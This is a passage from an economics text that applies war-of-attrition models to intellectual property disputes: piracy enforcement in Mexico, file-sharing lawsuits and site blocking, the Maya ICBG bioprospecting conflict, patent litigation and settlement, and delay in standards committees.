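Criminal enforcement then declined. *Criminal Enforcement of Intellectual Property Rights in Latin America* (Vélez and Vélez, 2025) compared 2012–2017 with 2018–2023 and found that new investigations fell by 30% for industrial property, such as trademarks, and by 77% for copyright. The prosecutors' specialised unit reported no raids, seizures or arrests from 2020 to April 2023, and its budget has fallen by 40% in real terms since 2018. Fewer than 1% of investigations ended in a conviction.

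Vélez and Vélez describe this as forbearance: the state chooses not to act against people who break the law and can reverse that choice later. Their figures come from official data, but their explanation relies on interviews with law firms, private investigators and industry associations, most of which work for rights owners. The prosecutors might have given other reasons, such as the need to deal with drug and human trafficking.

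A game between the industry and the pirates is an awkward model because police and prosecutors, who have their own priorities, carry out much of the enforcement for the industry. They can stop even when the industry would gain if they continued, and the industry can keep demanding raids that it would not find worth paying for itself.

Court cases fit the model better, because each side pays for as long as the case lasts. Vélez Salas and colleagues explain that Mexican law lets authorities seize goods quickly, but that the later stages are slow and allow constant appeals, which makes litigation an endurance race. But outlasting one seller in court does not stop the others.

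It is hard to tell from the halt in raids whether they had kept pirates out. If they had, copying should have increased once the raids stopped, but there are no reliable figures for copying before and after. Online streaming also spread in the same years, so its effect on copying would be hard to separate from that of the halt.

Raids resumed in November 2024 with Operación Limpieza ("Operation Clean-Up"). By October 2025, authorities had seized 376,071 counterfeit products worth 62.9 million pesos, according to IIPA's *2026 Special 301 Report on Copyright Protection and Enforcement* (2026). About 70% came from one shopping centre in Mexico City. The goods included clothes, toys and electronics with fake trademarks, so the figures are weak evidence about copied music and films. The campaign had led to no prosecutions by then, so traders who lost stock could buy more.

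The IIPA submitted these figures to the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which publishes an annual list of countries whose protection of intellectual property it considers inadequate. In 2025 the USTR moved Mexico from its Watch List to the more serious Priority Watch List, citing among other things a failure to investigate and prosecute piracy (Mexico News Daily, *US adds Mexico to priority watch list of IP offenders*). The IIPA wanted Mexico to stay there in 2026, but the USTR moved it back to the Watch List on 30 April, citing "important improvements on IP policy" (USTR 2026).

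Mexico's better rating isn't evidence of less copying. According to Marcasur's *Mexico and the 2026 Special 301 Report* (2026), an article by a Mexican law firm, the most significant improvements concerned patents and medicines. According to Opportimes' *Results of Operation Cleanup Insufficient to Combat Piracy in Mexico* (2026), the USTR still considered the raids insufficient and found that three well-known markets for pirated goods "continue to thrive". The USTR also noted that prosecutors had published no enforcement statistics for six years. The USTR isn't neutral, since it represents US trade interests and was preparing for a joint review of the trade agreement with Mexico and Canada.

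### Who replaces a pirate?

One of those three markets is San Juan de Dios in Guadalajara, where more than 3,000 sellers work at 1,600 stands. *Smugglers, Fayuqueros, Piratas* (Aguiar, 2013) traces how the market's sellers moved between illegal goods over about 30 years.

In the 1980s the market mainly sold smuggled electronics. A smuggler whom Aguiar calls Sergio paid the police about 3 million pesos ($270,000) a year in bribes to protect his own 10 or 12 stalls and 200 others, or roughly 14,000 pesos per stall. The bribes made staying more expensive, but they also gave the police an income that would end if the smugglers left. An official who takes bribes therefore wants the seller to stay, unlike a record company, which raises a pirate's costs to make him quit.

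Electronics smuggling collapsed in the mid-1990s because the NAFTA trade agreement removed tariffs in 1994. Ordinary shops could then sell imported televisions for about the same price as the smugglers, with a warranty and on credit. Sergio turned to copying films. He ran 20 video recorders for eight days, sold them and replaced them with new ones, so the equipment cost him almost nothing.

Other smugglers did the same, then recruited fruit, vegetable and craft sellers by offering them loans or discs to sell on consignment. As more stalls sold copies, prices fell. In the early 2000s a disc with ten songs cost 20 to 30 pesos. By 2012 a disc with 100 to 300 songs cost 10 to 15 pesos, so the price per song fell from at least 2 pesos to at most 0.15.

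Some pirates did leave the trade. Chinese importers took over much of the supply of blank discs, and a trader called Don Roberto gave up after an importer sent him inferior goods. But his departure didn't bring the record companies any closer to a monopoly, because other people were still selling copies.

This matches the free-entry formula and contradicts the version of the model in which the number of pirates only falls. Aguiar's evidence comes from one market and from traders willing to talk, so he may have missed some whom the police drove out permanently. But police pressure explains neither of the two largest changes he describes, the end of electronics smuggling and the fall in the price of copies.

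### Lawsuits against people who share files

Researchers can sometimes observe the same people online before and after an enforcement action. In 2003 the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) threatened to sue individuals who shared music files, and then did so. Internet News' *File-Sharing Dips After RIAA Threat* reported that visits to two file-sharing services fell by 15% and 16% in a week. The week ended on 6 July, so the Independence Day holiday may have caused some of the fall.

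Bhattacharjee, Gopal and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of legal threats on online music sharing activity*, tracked more than 2,000 file sharers through a series of legal threats and actions. Sharing fell, but plenty of music remained available on the networks. People who shared many files reacted differently from those who shared few. Because the threats applied to everyone at once, the study had no unaffected group for comparison, and some of the fall could have had other causes.

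The fall in sharing supports the assumption that higher expected costs make people quit. But a few remaining sharers can supply everybody, and anyone who downloads a song can start sharing it, so a departure doesn't necessarily leave less for everyone else.

People can also switch to a different way of copying. Under France's Hadopi law of 2009, internet users received two warnings for illegal file sharing and faced legal action after a third offence. The law applied only to peer-to-peer sharing, in which users exchange files directly, and not to streaming or downloads from a central site (Penard, 2014). The same study found no sign, in a survey of French internet users, that the law had deterred people from piracy or led pirates to copy less. Survey answers about illegal behaviour are less reliable than records of what people did, but the result is plausible because the law left other methods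 untouched.

### Closing and blocking websites

Closing a pirate website removes a supplier instead of threatening its users. In June 2011, police closed kino.to, a popular German site for unlicensed films and television. *Catch Me If You Can* (2018), by the economists Luis Aguiar, Jörg Claussen and Christian Peukert, studied the effect using records of the websites that individual Germans visited. An earlier version reported that in the four weeks after the closure, kino.to's users cut their use of pirate sites by about 30% but used licensed film sites only 2.5% more.

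Even that reduction was short-lived. Users switched to pirate sites that already existed, and new ones soon appeared, so the owners gained very little when the police drove out their strongest challenger. That site had dominated the market before the closure, but several shared it afterwards, which probably made the market harder for the police to disrupt again. This is strong evidence that the set of contestants is not fixed.

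Blocking many sites at once seems to work better. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) studied three rounds of court orders that required British internet providers to block pirate sites. It compared people who had used the blocked sites heavily with people who had used them less or not at all.

| Date | Sites blocked | Effect on the use of paid legal services |
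|---|---|---|
| May 2012 | 1 (The Pirate Bay) | no increase |
| Late 2013 | 19 | increase |
| November 2014 | 53 | increase |

In the last two rounds, former users of the blocked sites increased their use of legal subscription services by 7% to 12%. When only The Pirate Bay was blocked, most of its users found another pirate site or a way around the block. With many sites blocked, finding a substitute took more effort, and some people decided a legal service was easier.

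Later work by some of the same researchers found that legal viewing also rose after blocks in India and Brazil. These studies measured effects over months rather than years, so pirates may have recovered later. The research group, at Carnegie Mellon University, has received funding from the film industry's trade association. That doesn't make its results wrong, and the group also found that the 2012 block failed, which did little to help the industry's case. Independent replications would still be valuable.

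These blocks make a site harder for customers to reach, but the site can stay online and its owner's costs may barely change. The result depends mainly on how much trouble viewers will go to to reach the site. The model doesn't account for this because it includes only the two sides competing for the market.

The prize for driving out pirates is also smaller than in the model. *Copyright Professors and Economists* (Hughes and Smith, 2024) lists 35 peer-reviewed studies of the effects of copyright infringement. The earliest, which used data from 1994 to 1998, found that piracy had reduced CD sales by about 6.6%, so sales would have been about 7% higher without it. In the game, the company and the pirates split the market equally, so driving out the pirates doubles the company's sales. The 6.6% figure predates large-scale file sharing, and later losses may have been greater, but the assumption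 of an equal split would still need evidence.

### The effect of cheaper legal supply

If copying falls in a country where courts are blocking sites and legal streaming is becoming cheaper, either could be the cause. The British studies deal with this by comparing heavy users of the blocked sites with other people over the same months. Any new legal service was available to both groups, so it can't easily explain why only the heavy users changed their habits.

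Other researchers have tested whether legal supply reduces piracy when enforcement stays the same. In *The Effect of Subscription Video-on-Demand on Piracy* (2018), Godinho de Matos, Ferreira and Smith worked with a telecommunications company that gave randomly chosen households free films and television series for 45 days. All the households had previously used BitTorrent, a common file-sharing system. On average, free access did not make them less likely to use BitTorrent. But households whose tastes matched the films and series on offer were 18% less likely to use it and uploaded 45% less.

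So a legal service can reduce copying without making copying more expensive, but only if it has what people want to watch. The researchers estimated that the households would pay at most $3.25 a month for a catalogue as large as Netflix's in the United States, well below the price of a subscription. A 45-day trial also can't show whether people would change their habits permanently.

The end of electronics smuggling in Guadalajara is a similar case. Police had tried for many years to remove the smugglers and failed, but legal shops displaced them within a few years by selling the same goods on better terms. The IIPA acknowledges that high subscription costs and the spread of films and series across many services push Mexicans towards pirate sites. This admission is more credible than most of its claims because it conflicts with the industry's interest in blaming weak enforcement.

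Cheap legal supply reduces the pirates' prize instead of raising their costs. A smaller prize should make pirates leave sooner, so the result is consistent with the model's basic reasoning. It also makes the market less attractive to newcomers, which raiding individual sellers may not do. However, lower prices also reduce the industry's own prize.

### The Maya ICBG project

Healers in Chiapas took three years to stop a bioprospecting project that had far more money than they did. In 1998 the International Cooperative Biodiversity Groups (ICBG), a US government programme, awarded about $2.5 million over five years to a search for medicines among plants that the highland Maya use. Brent Berlin, an anthropologist at the University of Georgia, led the project with Elois Ann Berlin. Their partners were ECOSUR, a Mexican research institute, and Molecular Nature, a small Welsh company.

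The sides disagreed about who could speak for Maya knowledge. In *Community Autonomy and the Maya ICBG Project in Chiapas, Mexico* (2004), the Berlins argue that the communities themselves had the right to decide, and that nearly 50 of them agreed to take part. The project set up PROMAYA, a non-profit organisation, to receive a share of any royalties and spend it for the benefit of the Maya.

COMPITCH, a council of traditional healers' and midwives' organisations, rejected this, arguing that a few dozen communities couldn't consent on behalf of all the others with the same knowledge. The Canadian campaign group RAFI, later called ETC Group, took up its case in 1999 and called the project biopiracy. The critics also objected that the researchers had created the body meant to represent the Maya. The Berlins replied that COMPITCH didn't represent most communities either, and that outsiders had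 misrepresented the project.

Both sides had a point. Nobody had authority to speak for the highland Maya as a whole, and Mexican law didn't specify whose consent was enough. Some communities had chosen to accommodate the project while an organisation of healers resisted it, whereas the game treats the healers as a single player.

The possible gains were large but remote. The company might have found a valuable drug, the researchers would have learned more about Maya medicine, and the communities would have received royalties and help with projects such as medicinal gardens. But very few plant compounds become drugs, and those that do take years. COMPITCH wanted control over how outsiders used the knowledge, so a share of uncertain royalties didn't settle its objection.

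Delay hurt the project more than its opponents. The dispute lasted about two years, or 40% of the grant's term. During that time the researchers could not carry out the drug tests that were the purpose of the project, because they never got the government permit they needed. Each month of delay also made the project more of a political liability for ECOSUR. COMPITCH spent time and effort on its campaign, but it had no deadline, and its members could keep using their plants.

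ECOSUR withdrew in the autumn of 2001, and the US programme then ended the project. ETC Group celebrated this as a victory for indigenous people. The Berlins thought the project should have succeeded and regarded its end as a loss for the communities that had wanted it.

The outcome supports the prediction that, when both sides are equally likely to be stubborn, the side that loses more from delay concedes first. It also fits the bioprospecting game, in which a company stays out if resistance makes entry too expensive. But this is only one case, and the side that stood to lose more from delay also lacked a permit, so the project might have ended even if delay had done it no harm.

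COMPITCH didn't win a prize when the project ended, either. There were never any royalties, and the communities that had agreed to take part lost whatever they might have gained. The healers could still use their knowledge, but they had no exclusive right to stop another company from using it. COMPITCH had therefore also asked for a moratorium on all bioprospecting in Mexico until the law protected indigenous knowledge.

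## Patent disputes between an owner and an entrant

The search for Maya medicines ended before anyone had a patent. Once a firm has a patent, it can sue a competitor that seems to be using its invention. Both firms then pay lawyers until the owner drops the suit, the competitor leaves the market, or the case ends. *How Do Firms Resolve Patent Disputes?*, by Lin, Liu and Whalley, cites a 2015 survey in which taking a single-patent case through trial typically cost $5 million when more than $25 million was at stake.

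A patent dispute between an owner and an entrant looks like a war of attrition, except that a court may end the case before either side concedes, and the two sides can split the prize through a royalty.

### What a court changes

Suppose winning is worth 100 to each side, each pays 30 a year to keep fighting, and each has an even chance in court. If no court ruled, each side would concede at a rate of 30/100, or 0.3 a year, and the case would last 20 months on average. Now suppose rulings come at a rate of 0.4 a year, or after 2.5 years on average if neither side concedes. The chance of a ruling is then worth 0.4 × 50 = 20 a year to each side. The chance that the rival concedes has to cover only the remaining 10 of the yearly cost, so each side's concession rate falls to 0.1 a year.

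Cases still end at a combined rate of 0.6 a year (0.1 from each side's concessions and 0.4 from court rulings) and last 20 months on average, but the court now decides two thirds of them. If courts were slightly faster, more cases would end in a ruling and fewer in a concession, but disputes would last just as long. If rulings came at a rate above 0.6 a year, the expected gain from waiting for one would exceed the cost of waiting, and neither side would ever concede.

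In this example each side expects to gain nothing by fighting, so both would be better off agreeing on a royalty. To explain why some firms still fight, economists usually assume that the two sides disagree about their chances or that one knows something the other doesn't. Lin and colleagues offer an explanation that works even if both firms have the same information.

### Suing, quitting and settling when demand varies

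In the model, an owner has a monopoly until a challenger enters with a product based on similar technology. Demand varies randomly, and both firms' profits are proportional to it. If the owner sues, each firm pays legal costs at a steady rate until the case ends. A ruling can come at any moment and takes 2.5 years on average in the main calculations. Both firms know the probability that the owner will win, which is 50% in these calculations. If the owner wins, the challenger must leave the market. Otherwise, both firms stay.

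Before a ruling, the owner can withdraw, the challenger can leave the market, or the two can settle on a royalty, which is a fixed share of the challenger's future profits. The owner proposes the share, and the challenger decides when to accept. They can also settle before the owner sues.

Higher demand raises the stakes but not the legal costs. Owners therefore sue when demand is high, and firms quit or settle when it is low. In the main example, the owner sues once demand has risen about 75% above its starting level. If the court hasn't ruled by the time demand has fallen to about 25% below the starting level, the firms settle.

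Both firms keep litigating after the case starts to look like a bad investment. By the model's formula, the owner withdraws only when its expected gain from a ruling has fallen to 74% of its expected legal costs, given an interest rate of 5% and the demand volatility of 30% used in the main calculations. It keeps paying because demand may recover, and it can still withdraw later if demand doesn't. With a volatility of 50%, it would wait until the expected gain had fallen to 60% of the costs.

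In Lin and colleagues' model, each firm has a minimum level of demand below which it would stop paying its lawyers even if it expected the other to quit first. The firm with the lower minimum would outlast its rival. If their prospects in court are about even, this is the firm with more at stake for each dollar of legal costs. Which firm would quit first is therefore not random, and the model avoids the odd result of the mixed equilibrium, in which the side with higher costs wins more often.

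### The gain-to-loss ratio

Whether the firms can settle depends largely on the gain-to-loss ratio, Lin and colleagues' term for the profit the challenger gains by entering the market divided by the profit the owner loses. In both cases in the table, the owner earned 100 a year before the challenger arrived and has an even chance of winning in court.

| | Similar products | Different products |
|---|---|---|
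| Owner's profit after entry | 40 | 70 |
| Challenger's profit | 40 | 40 |
| Gain-to-loss ratio | 40/60 = 0.67 | 40/30 = 1.33 |
| Total profit if both stay | 80 | 110 |
| Expected total profit after a ruling | 90 | 105 |
| Lowest royalty the owner would accept, ignoring legal costs | 30 | 15 |
| Highest royalty the challenger would pay, ignoring legal costs | 20 | 20 |

With similar products, the owner has an even chance of recovering 60 a year, so it wants at least 30 to drop the case. The challenger has an even chance of losing 40 a year, so it will pay at most 20. They can settle only if the legal costs they save cover the difference of 10. With different products, they could agree on anything between 15 and 20 even without legal costs. Lin and colleagues focus on ratios up to 1, because above 1 the firms earn more in total by sharing the market and have a strong reason to settle.

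If demand halves, the gap of 10 shrinks to 5 while legal costs stay the same, which is why firms with a low ratio settle only in a slump. If the ratio is very low, the slump would have to be so deep that one firm would be close to quitting. The other firm would then do better to wait for it to quit than to compromise, so below some minimum ratio the firms never settle. At somewhat higher ratios they settle during the case, and at still higher ones they settle before the case starts, but only when the owner is about to sue, since the challenger has no reason to start paying royalties sooner than it must.

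The owner is therefore most likely to keep its monopoly against the challengers who compete hardest with it. But this result depends on what the firms are allowed to agree to. If their products are similar, the owner could pay the challenger 25 a year to stay out of the market. The owner would keep 75 instead of the 70 it could expect from a ruling, and the challenger would get 25 instead of 20. Competition authorities often object to such deals because customers go on paying monopoly prices. The model leaves out these deals, so a low ratio rules out a royalty but not every kind of settlement.

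The model also assumes that an owner who wins gets its monopoly back. In *How Are Patent Cases Resolved?*, Kesan and Ball (2006) studied US patent cases filed in 1995, 1997 and 2000, and counted 207 in which a court found infringement at trial or by summary judgment (a ruling without a trial). Courts issued permanent injunctions, which are orders to stop using the invention, in fewer than a third as many cases decided in these ways. If a court only awards money, the challenger may stay in the market, and the firms can no longer expect a higher total profit from a ruling than from a settlement. *Innovation and Litigation* (2026) argues that more frequent injunctions would favour established firms but could raise or lower innovation.

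### Volatile demand and unequal staying power

Lin and colleagues find that volatile demand makes settlement less likely because it raises the minimum ratio at which firms can settle. They explain that volatility makes every option more valuable, but adds most to the value of waiting for someone to quit. An earlier version of the model, in Lin, Liu and Whalley's *A Real Options Model of Patent Litigation* (2024), gave almost the opposite explanation. There, volatility raises the value of settling during a case more than the value of quitting, but it also makes suing more attractive, so fewer firms settle beforehand. The result seems more reliable than either explanation. To support it, they cite a finding that firms with volatile cash flows face more litigation, but this comes from a study of newly listed companies and provides little evidence about patents.

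Unequal staying power also makes settlement less likely. An owner that can outlast the challenger may soon have the whole market, so it asks for a higher royalty than the challenger will pay. If the challenger can hold out longer, it offers less than the owner will accept. In several of the earlier models, equal rivals fight, while unequal rivals avoid a long contest because the weaker one leaves at once. When a royalty can divide the prize, however, equal rivals are the most likely to settle.

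A strong owner may not need to sue. If demand falls so low that the challenger would quit during a lawsuit, the threat of suing is enough to drive it out.

In the United States each side normally pays its own lawyers, while under the "English rule" the loser pays for both. In the model, the English rule helps the challenger rather than whichever side is more likely to win, because a challenger that loses has to leave the market and can't pay the owner's costs, whereas an owner that loses still has a business and must pay.

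Suppose each side expects to spend 10 on a case, rulings take 2.5 years on average and the interest rate is 5%. If the owner has an even chance of winning, the English rule raises its expected costs to 14.4 and cuts the challenger's to 5.6. The owner becomes more likely to give up first and has to accept a lower royalty. If the owner's chance of winning is 80%, its expected costs are 11.8 and the challenger's are 8.2. A stronger patent makes the two sides more equal under the English rule, which helps them settle. Under the American rule, it often makes settlement less likely, because it adds to the advantage of an owner that could already outlast the challenger.

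Challengers have this advantage only if they have no other money. A large company with several products could pay the owner's costs if it lost, so it would not have this advantage. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their results might change if challengers had other income and courts could award damages.

They derive predictions about how often firms sue and settle, but don't test them on actual cases. Their model also leaves out disagreement about who will win, which may matter as much as demand. Using a related model, Liu and Lin find in *Commercialise or Sleep?* that small differences in belief make settlement easier, while large ones lead to lawsuits over patents that nobody has yet used in a product.

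### How patent cases end

Only about 5% of patent cases reach a trial, so writers on patents used to say that the other 95% settle. Kesan and Ball checked this by reading the court records of 5,206 cases.

| Year filed | Settled or probably settled | Ruling or verdict | Ended in another way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 65% | 16% | 18% |
| 1997 | 66% | 13% | 20% |
| 2000 | 68% | 11% | 20% |

In 12% to 13% of cases, the plaintiff dropped the suit before the defendant answered the complaint. Kesan and Ball write that about 80% of cases settled, which fits their tables only if these early withdrawals count as settlements.

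It is hard to say how many of these cases ended as a war of attrition would, with one side conceding. An owner that drops a suit may have given up or made a private deal. A settlement can also be a concession by one side. Of the 3,370 cases that Kesan and Ball class as settled or probably settled, 316 came with a permanent injunction, which may mean that the challenger agreed to stop selling its product.

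Settling seems to save money. Cases that ended in a ruling lasted 679 to 867 days on average, depending on the year, while settled cases lasted 404 to 440. Cases with rulings also produced three to four times as many documents. But some of this difference arises because a case must last a while before a court can rule on it, and the disputes that get that far may have been harder from the start.

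Court records also leave out disputes that never became lawsuits. Firms with many patents can trade permission to use them instead of suing. According to *Enforcement of Patent Rights in the United States*, each patent has a 2% chance of ending up in court if it belongs to a small company with 100 patents, compared with 0.5% if it belongs to a similar company with 500. That works out to an average of 2 patents in court for the first company and 2.5 for the second, so a larger collection lowers the risk for each patent without reducing the total number in court.

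### Does a long case become more likely to end?

If each side concedes at a constant rate, a case that has run for two years is no closer to its end than a new one. Morgan (2005), in *Supplemental Notes on Wars of Attrition*, told business students at Berkeley that this is true of technology patent disputes. He credited the finding to the former Microsoft executive Nathan Myhrvold and colleagues, but gave no reference.

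Kesan and Ball's figures allow a rough check. The table combines the three years and counts every kind of ending, including rulings.

| Quarter after filing | Cases still open at the start | Share that ended during the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,206 | 13% |
| 2 | 4,544 | 22% |
| 3 | 3,541 | 21% |
| 4 | 2,802 | 22% |
| 5 | 2,184 | 21% |
| 6 | 1,723 | 20% |
| 7 | 1,375 | 20% |
| 8 | 1,106 | 16% |

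The rate is low in the first quarter, nearly constant for the next year and a half, and then drops. On these figures, the claim is a fair approximation for much of a typical case.

Galasso and Schankerman (2008), in *Patent Thickets and the Market for Innovation*, found instead that the rate at which cases end rises as they age. They used 9,219 US cases filed between 1975 and 2000, accounted for differences between patents, courts and years, and rejected a constant rate. They estimate that a case is about 21% more likely to end in the next month each time its age doubles.

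Both results can be right if some disputes are easy and others hard. The easy ones end first, leaving the hard ones, so the overall rate can stay flat even though each case becomes more likely to end as it gets older. Galasso and Schankerman's rising rate could also come partly from the slow first quarter, because the curve they fitted can only rise throughout, fall throughout or stay flat.

As with the dung flies, a constant rate of disputes ending wouldn't prove that the contestants are playing a war of attrition, since rulings that arrive at random would produce the same pattern. A war of attrition could also produce a varying rate, because firms should concede faster once preparing for trial raises their costs, or as a patent nears the end of its life.

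### What makes cases longer

A better test is whether cases last longer when more is at stake, and they seem to. Galasso and Schankerman found that cases over the patents most cited by later patents, a common sign of value, lasted about 30% longer than cases over the least cited. But other theories predict this too.

In their own model, the challenger knows its chance of losing in court and the owner doesn't. The owner makes one settlement offer, and challengers with strong cases refuse it. Suppose the dispute is worth 100 and a trial would cost the two sides 40 in total. At the owner's best offer, challengers refuse if their chance of losing is below 60%. If the dispute is worth only 50, the best offer is smaller, and challengers refuse only if their chance of losing is below 20%. Higher stakes therefore lead to longer disputes in this model too, although neither side is trying to outlast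 the other.

The same reasoning led Galasso and Schankerman to expect quicker settlements when a product needs patents from many different owners, since each patent is then worth less. They found a small effect, with a one-standard-deviation increase in the spread of ownership shortening a dispute by 22 days. But a firm that needs more patents may also face more disputes, so its total delay can still rise.

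A larger change followed the creation of a single US appeals court for patents in 1982. Disputes became about six months shorter on average, and the share that reached a final judgment at trial fell from 17.2% to 5.9%. Galasso and Schankerman attribute the change to the new court making outcomes easier to predict, and they found larger effects where lower courts had been least predictable. But the number of suits also rose from about 185 a year to 550, so part of the fall could be because firms took different kinds of dispute to court.

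Haus and Juranek (2013), in *Law and Economics of Litigation*, looked at who was involved in 544 US cases filed between 2004 and 2007. They measured the length of each case in days and in entries in the court record. They counted every case that a party ended voluntarily as a settlement, so their settlement rate, about 88%, is much higher than Kesan and Ball's.

Haus and Juranek estimate that a two-party case has about 70% more entries if one party is among the world's 2,000 largest companies, and about 40% fewer if one party is a "patent troll", a firm that licenses patents without making anything. They had expected both kinds of party to shorten cases, because skilled legal departments make it cheaper to fight hard, so the two sides together spend more and can save more by settling. In a war of attrition, cheaper fighting should make cases longer, which fits the result for large companies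 but not for trolls.

The gain-to-loss ratio may explain the trolls' behaviour. A firm that sells nothing loses no customers to a challenger, so it has no monopoly to recover and good reason to take a royalty. Haus and Juranek suggest that large companies may fight for longer because their disputes are worth more. They also found that cases over more patents, or more frequently cited ones, had more entries in the record, but this result disappeared when they measured length in days.

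### When one ruling informs every challenger

A patent owner may face several possible challengers. If one of them pays for a court case that invalidates the patent, all of them can use the invention. Choi (1998), in *Patent Litigation as an Information-Transmission Mechanism*, showed that challengers may therefore each wait for another to enter first, or may race to be first, depending on how strong the patent is. He also found that a stronger patent can leave its owner worse off.

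Suppose, for example, that a monopoly is worth 100 to its owner. If one challenger enters, each of the two firms is worth 40, and if two enter, each of the three is worth 20. A lawsuit costs each side 14. If the court upholds the patent, no challenger can stay, and if it doesn't, both can enter.

| | Court upholds patent with probability 25% | With probability 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Value to a challenger of being sued | 15 − 14 = 1 | 13 − 14 = −1 |
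| Value to a challenger if the other is sued | 15 | 13 |
| Value to the owner of suing | 26 | 34 |
| Value to the owner of tolerating one challenger | the second follows | 40 |

At 25%, a challenger can still expect a small gain if the owner sues it. The owner sues the first challenger because tolerating it would achieve nothing, as the second would soon follow. The first challenger gets 1 and the other gets 15, so each wants the other to enter first. This is a war of attrition with a prize of 14. Waiting costs each challenger only the interest on 1, or 0.05 a year at 5%, so each enters at a rate of about 0.4% a year. The patent will probably expire before anyone challenges it, and the owner keeps its monopoly in the meantime.

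At 35%, the second challenger would lose money if the owner sued it, so it stays out. The owner can then tolerate the first challenger and keep 40, which is better than the 34 it would get by suing, but it loses the monopoly it would have kept with a weaker patent. The challengers now race to enter, because the first gets 40 and the second gets nothing.

The challengers wait at 25% only if they act separately. If they shared the legal costs, each could expect to gain 15 − 7 = 8 by entering, and neither would need to wait. The example also leaves out what the first challenger earns while the case is in court. If those earnings exceeded 14, the challengers would race at 25% too.

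Choi suggests that the effect of a ruling on other challengers may help explain why owners sometimes put off suing. At 35%, the owner in the example has a good reason to leave the first challenger alone, since losing in court would let in the second as well.

Having several challengers can also help an owner. *A Model of Patent Trolls* (Choi and Gerlach, 2018) shows that a troll may be able to credibly threaten to sue several firms even if a threat against any one of them alone wouldn't be credible. Suppose a suit costs 14 and has an even chance of winning 20. It isn't worth bringing against a single firm, because the expected award is only 10. But if a victory would persuade a second firm to pay 20 without a fight, the expected gain from the first suit rises to 20.

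### Delay in standards committees

Owners of rival technologies can also hold each other up without going to court. Committees that set technical standards usually need broad agreement, so a firm that wants its own technology in the standard can keep objecting to the alternative. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Joseph Farrell and Timothy Simcoe, 2012) models this as a war of attrition. Two firms each back a proposal and know the quality of only their own. Both gain from having a standard, but the firm whose proposal wins gains more. A firm with a better proposal has more to gain from winning, so it holds out longer, and the committee adopts the better proposal after a delay.

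The delay is only sometimes worth it. Suppose the quality of each proposal is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and a standard is worth 100 times its quality to the two firms together. Tossing a coin would give an average quality of 1/2, worth 50, without any delay. Holding out raises the average quality to 2/3, worth about 67, so the firms are better off together only if they lose less than about 17 by waiting.

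| Winner's and loser's shares of the value | Lost through delay | Left after a war of attrition | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 7 | 60 | 50 |
| 75% and 25% | 17 | 50 | 50 |
| 90% and 10% | 27 | 40 | 50 |

Holding out is better for the firms as a group only if the loser gets more than a third of what the winner gets. Requiring owners to license their patents cheaply would narrow this gap and shorten the delay. Farrell and Simcoe show that such a requirement can also give firms more reason to improve their proposals beforehand. A neutral chair who breaks deadlocks can do better than a coin toss or an unlimited contest, even without knowing which proposal is better, because firms with weak proposals have time to drop out first.

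In *Standard Setting Committees*, Simcoe (2012) looked for this kind of delay at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The task force's work slowed between 1993 and 2003, as the internet became commercial and more participants came from companies. Simcoe compared the standards with the task force's other documents, which firms have less reason to fight over because they aren't standards, and linked the slowdown in standards to conflicts over who would profit.

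The comparison makes it less likely that the whole process had become overloaded, since overload should have delayed both kinds of document. It is weaker evidence for the idea that firms were trying to outlast each other. In Simcoe's model, committee members bargain over a technology that can improve while they talk, so some delay is useful. Companies may also have joined the committees with the hardest technical problems, which would have taken longer to solve without anyone holding out.
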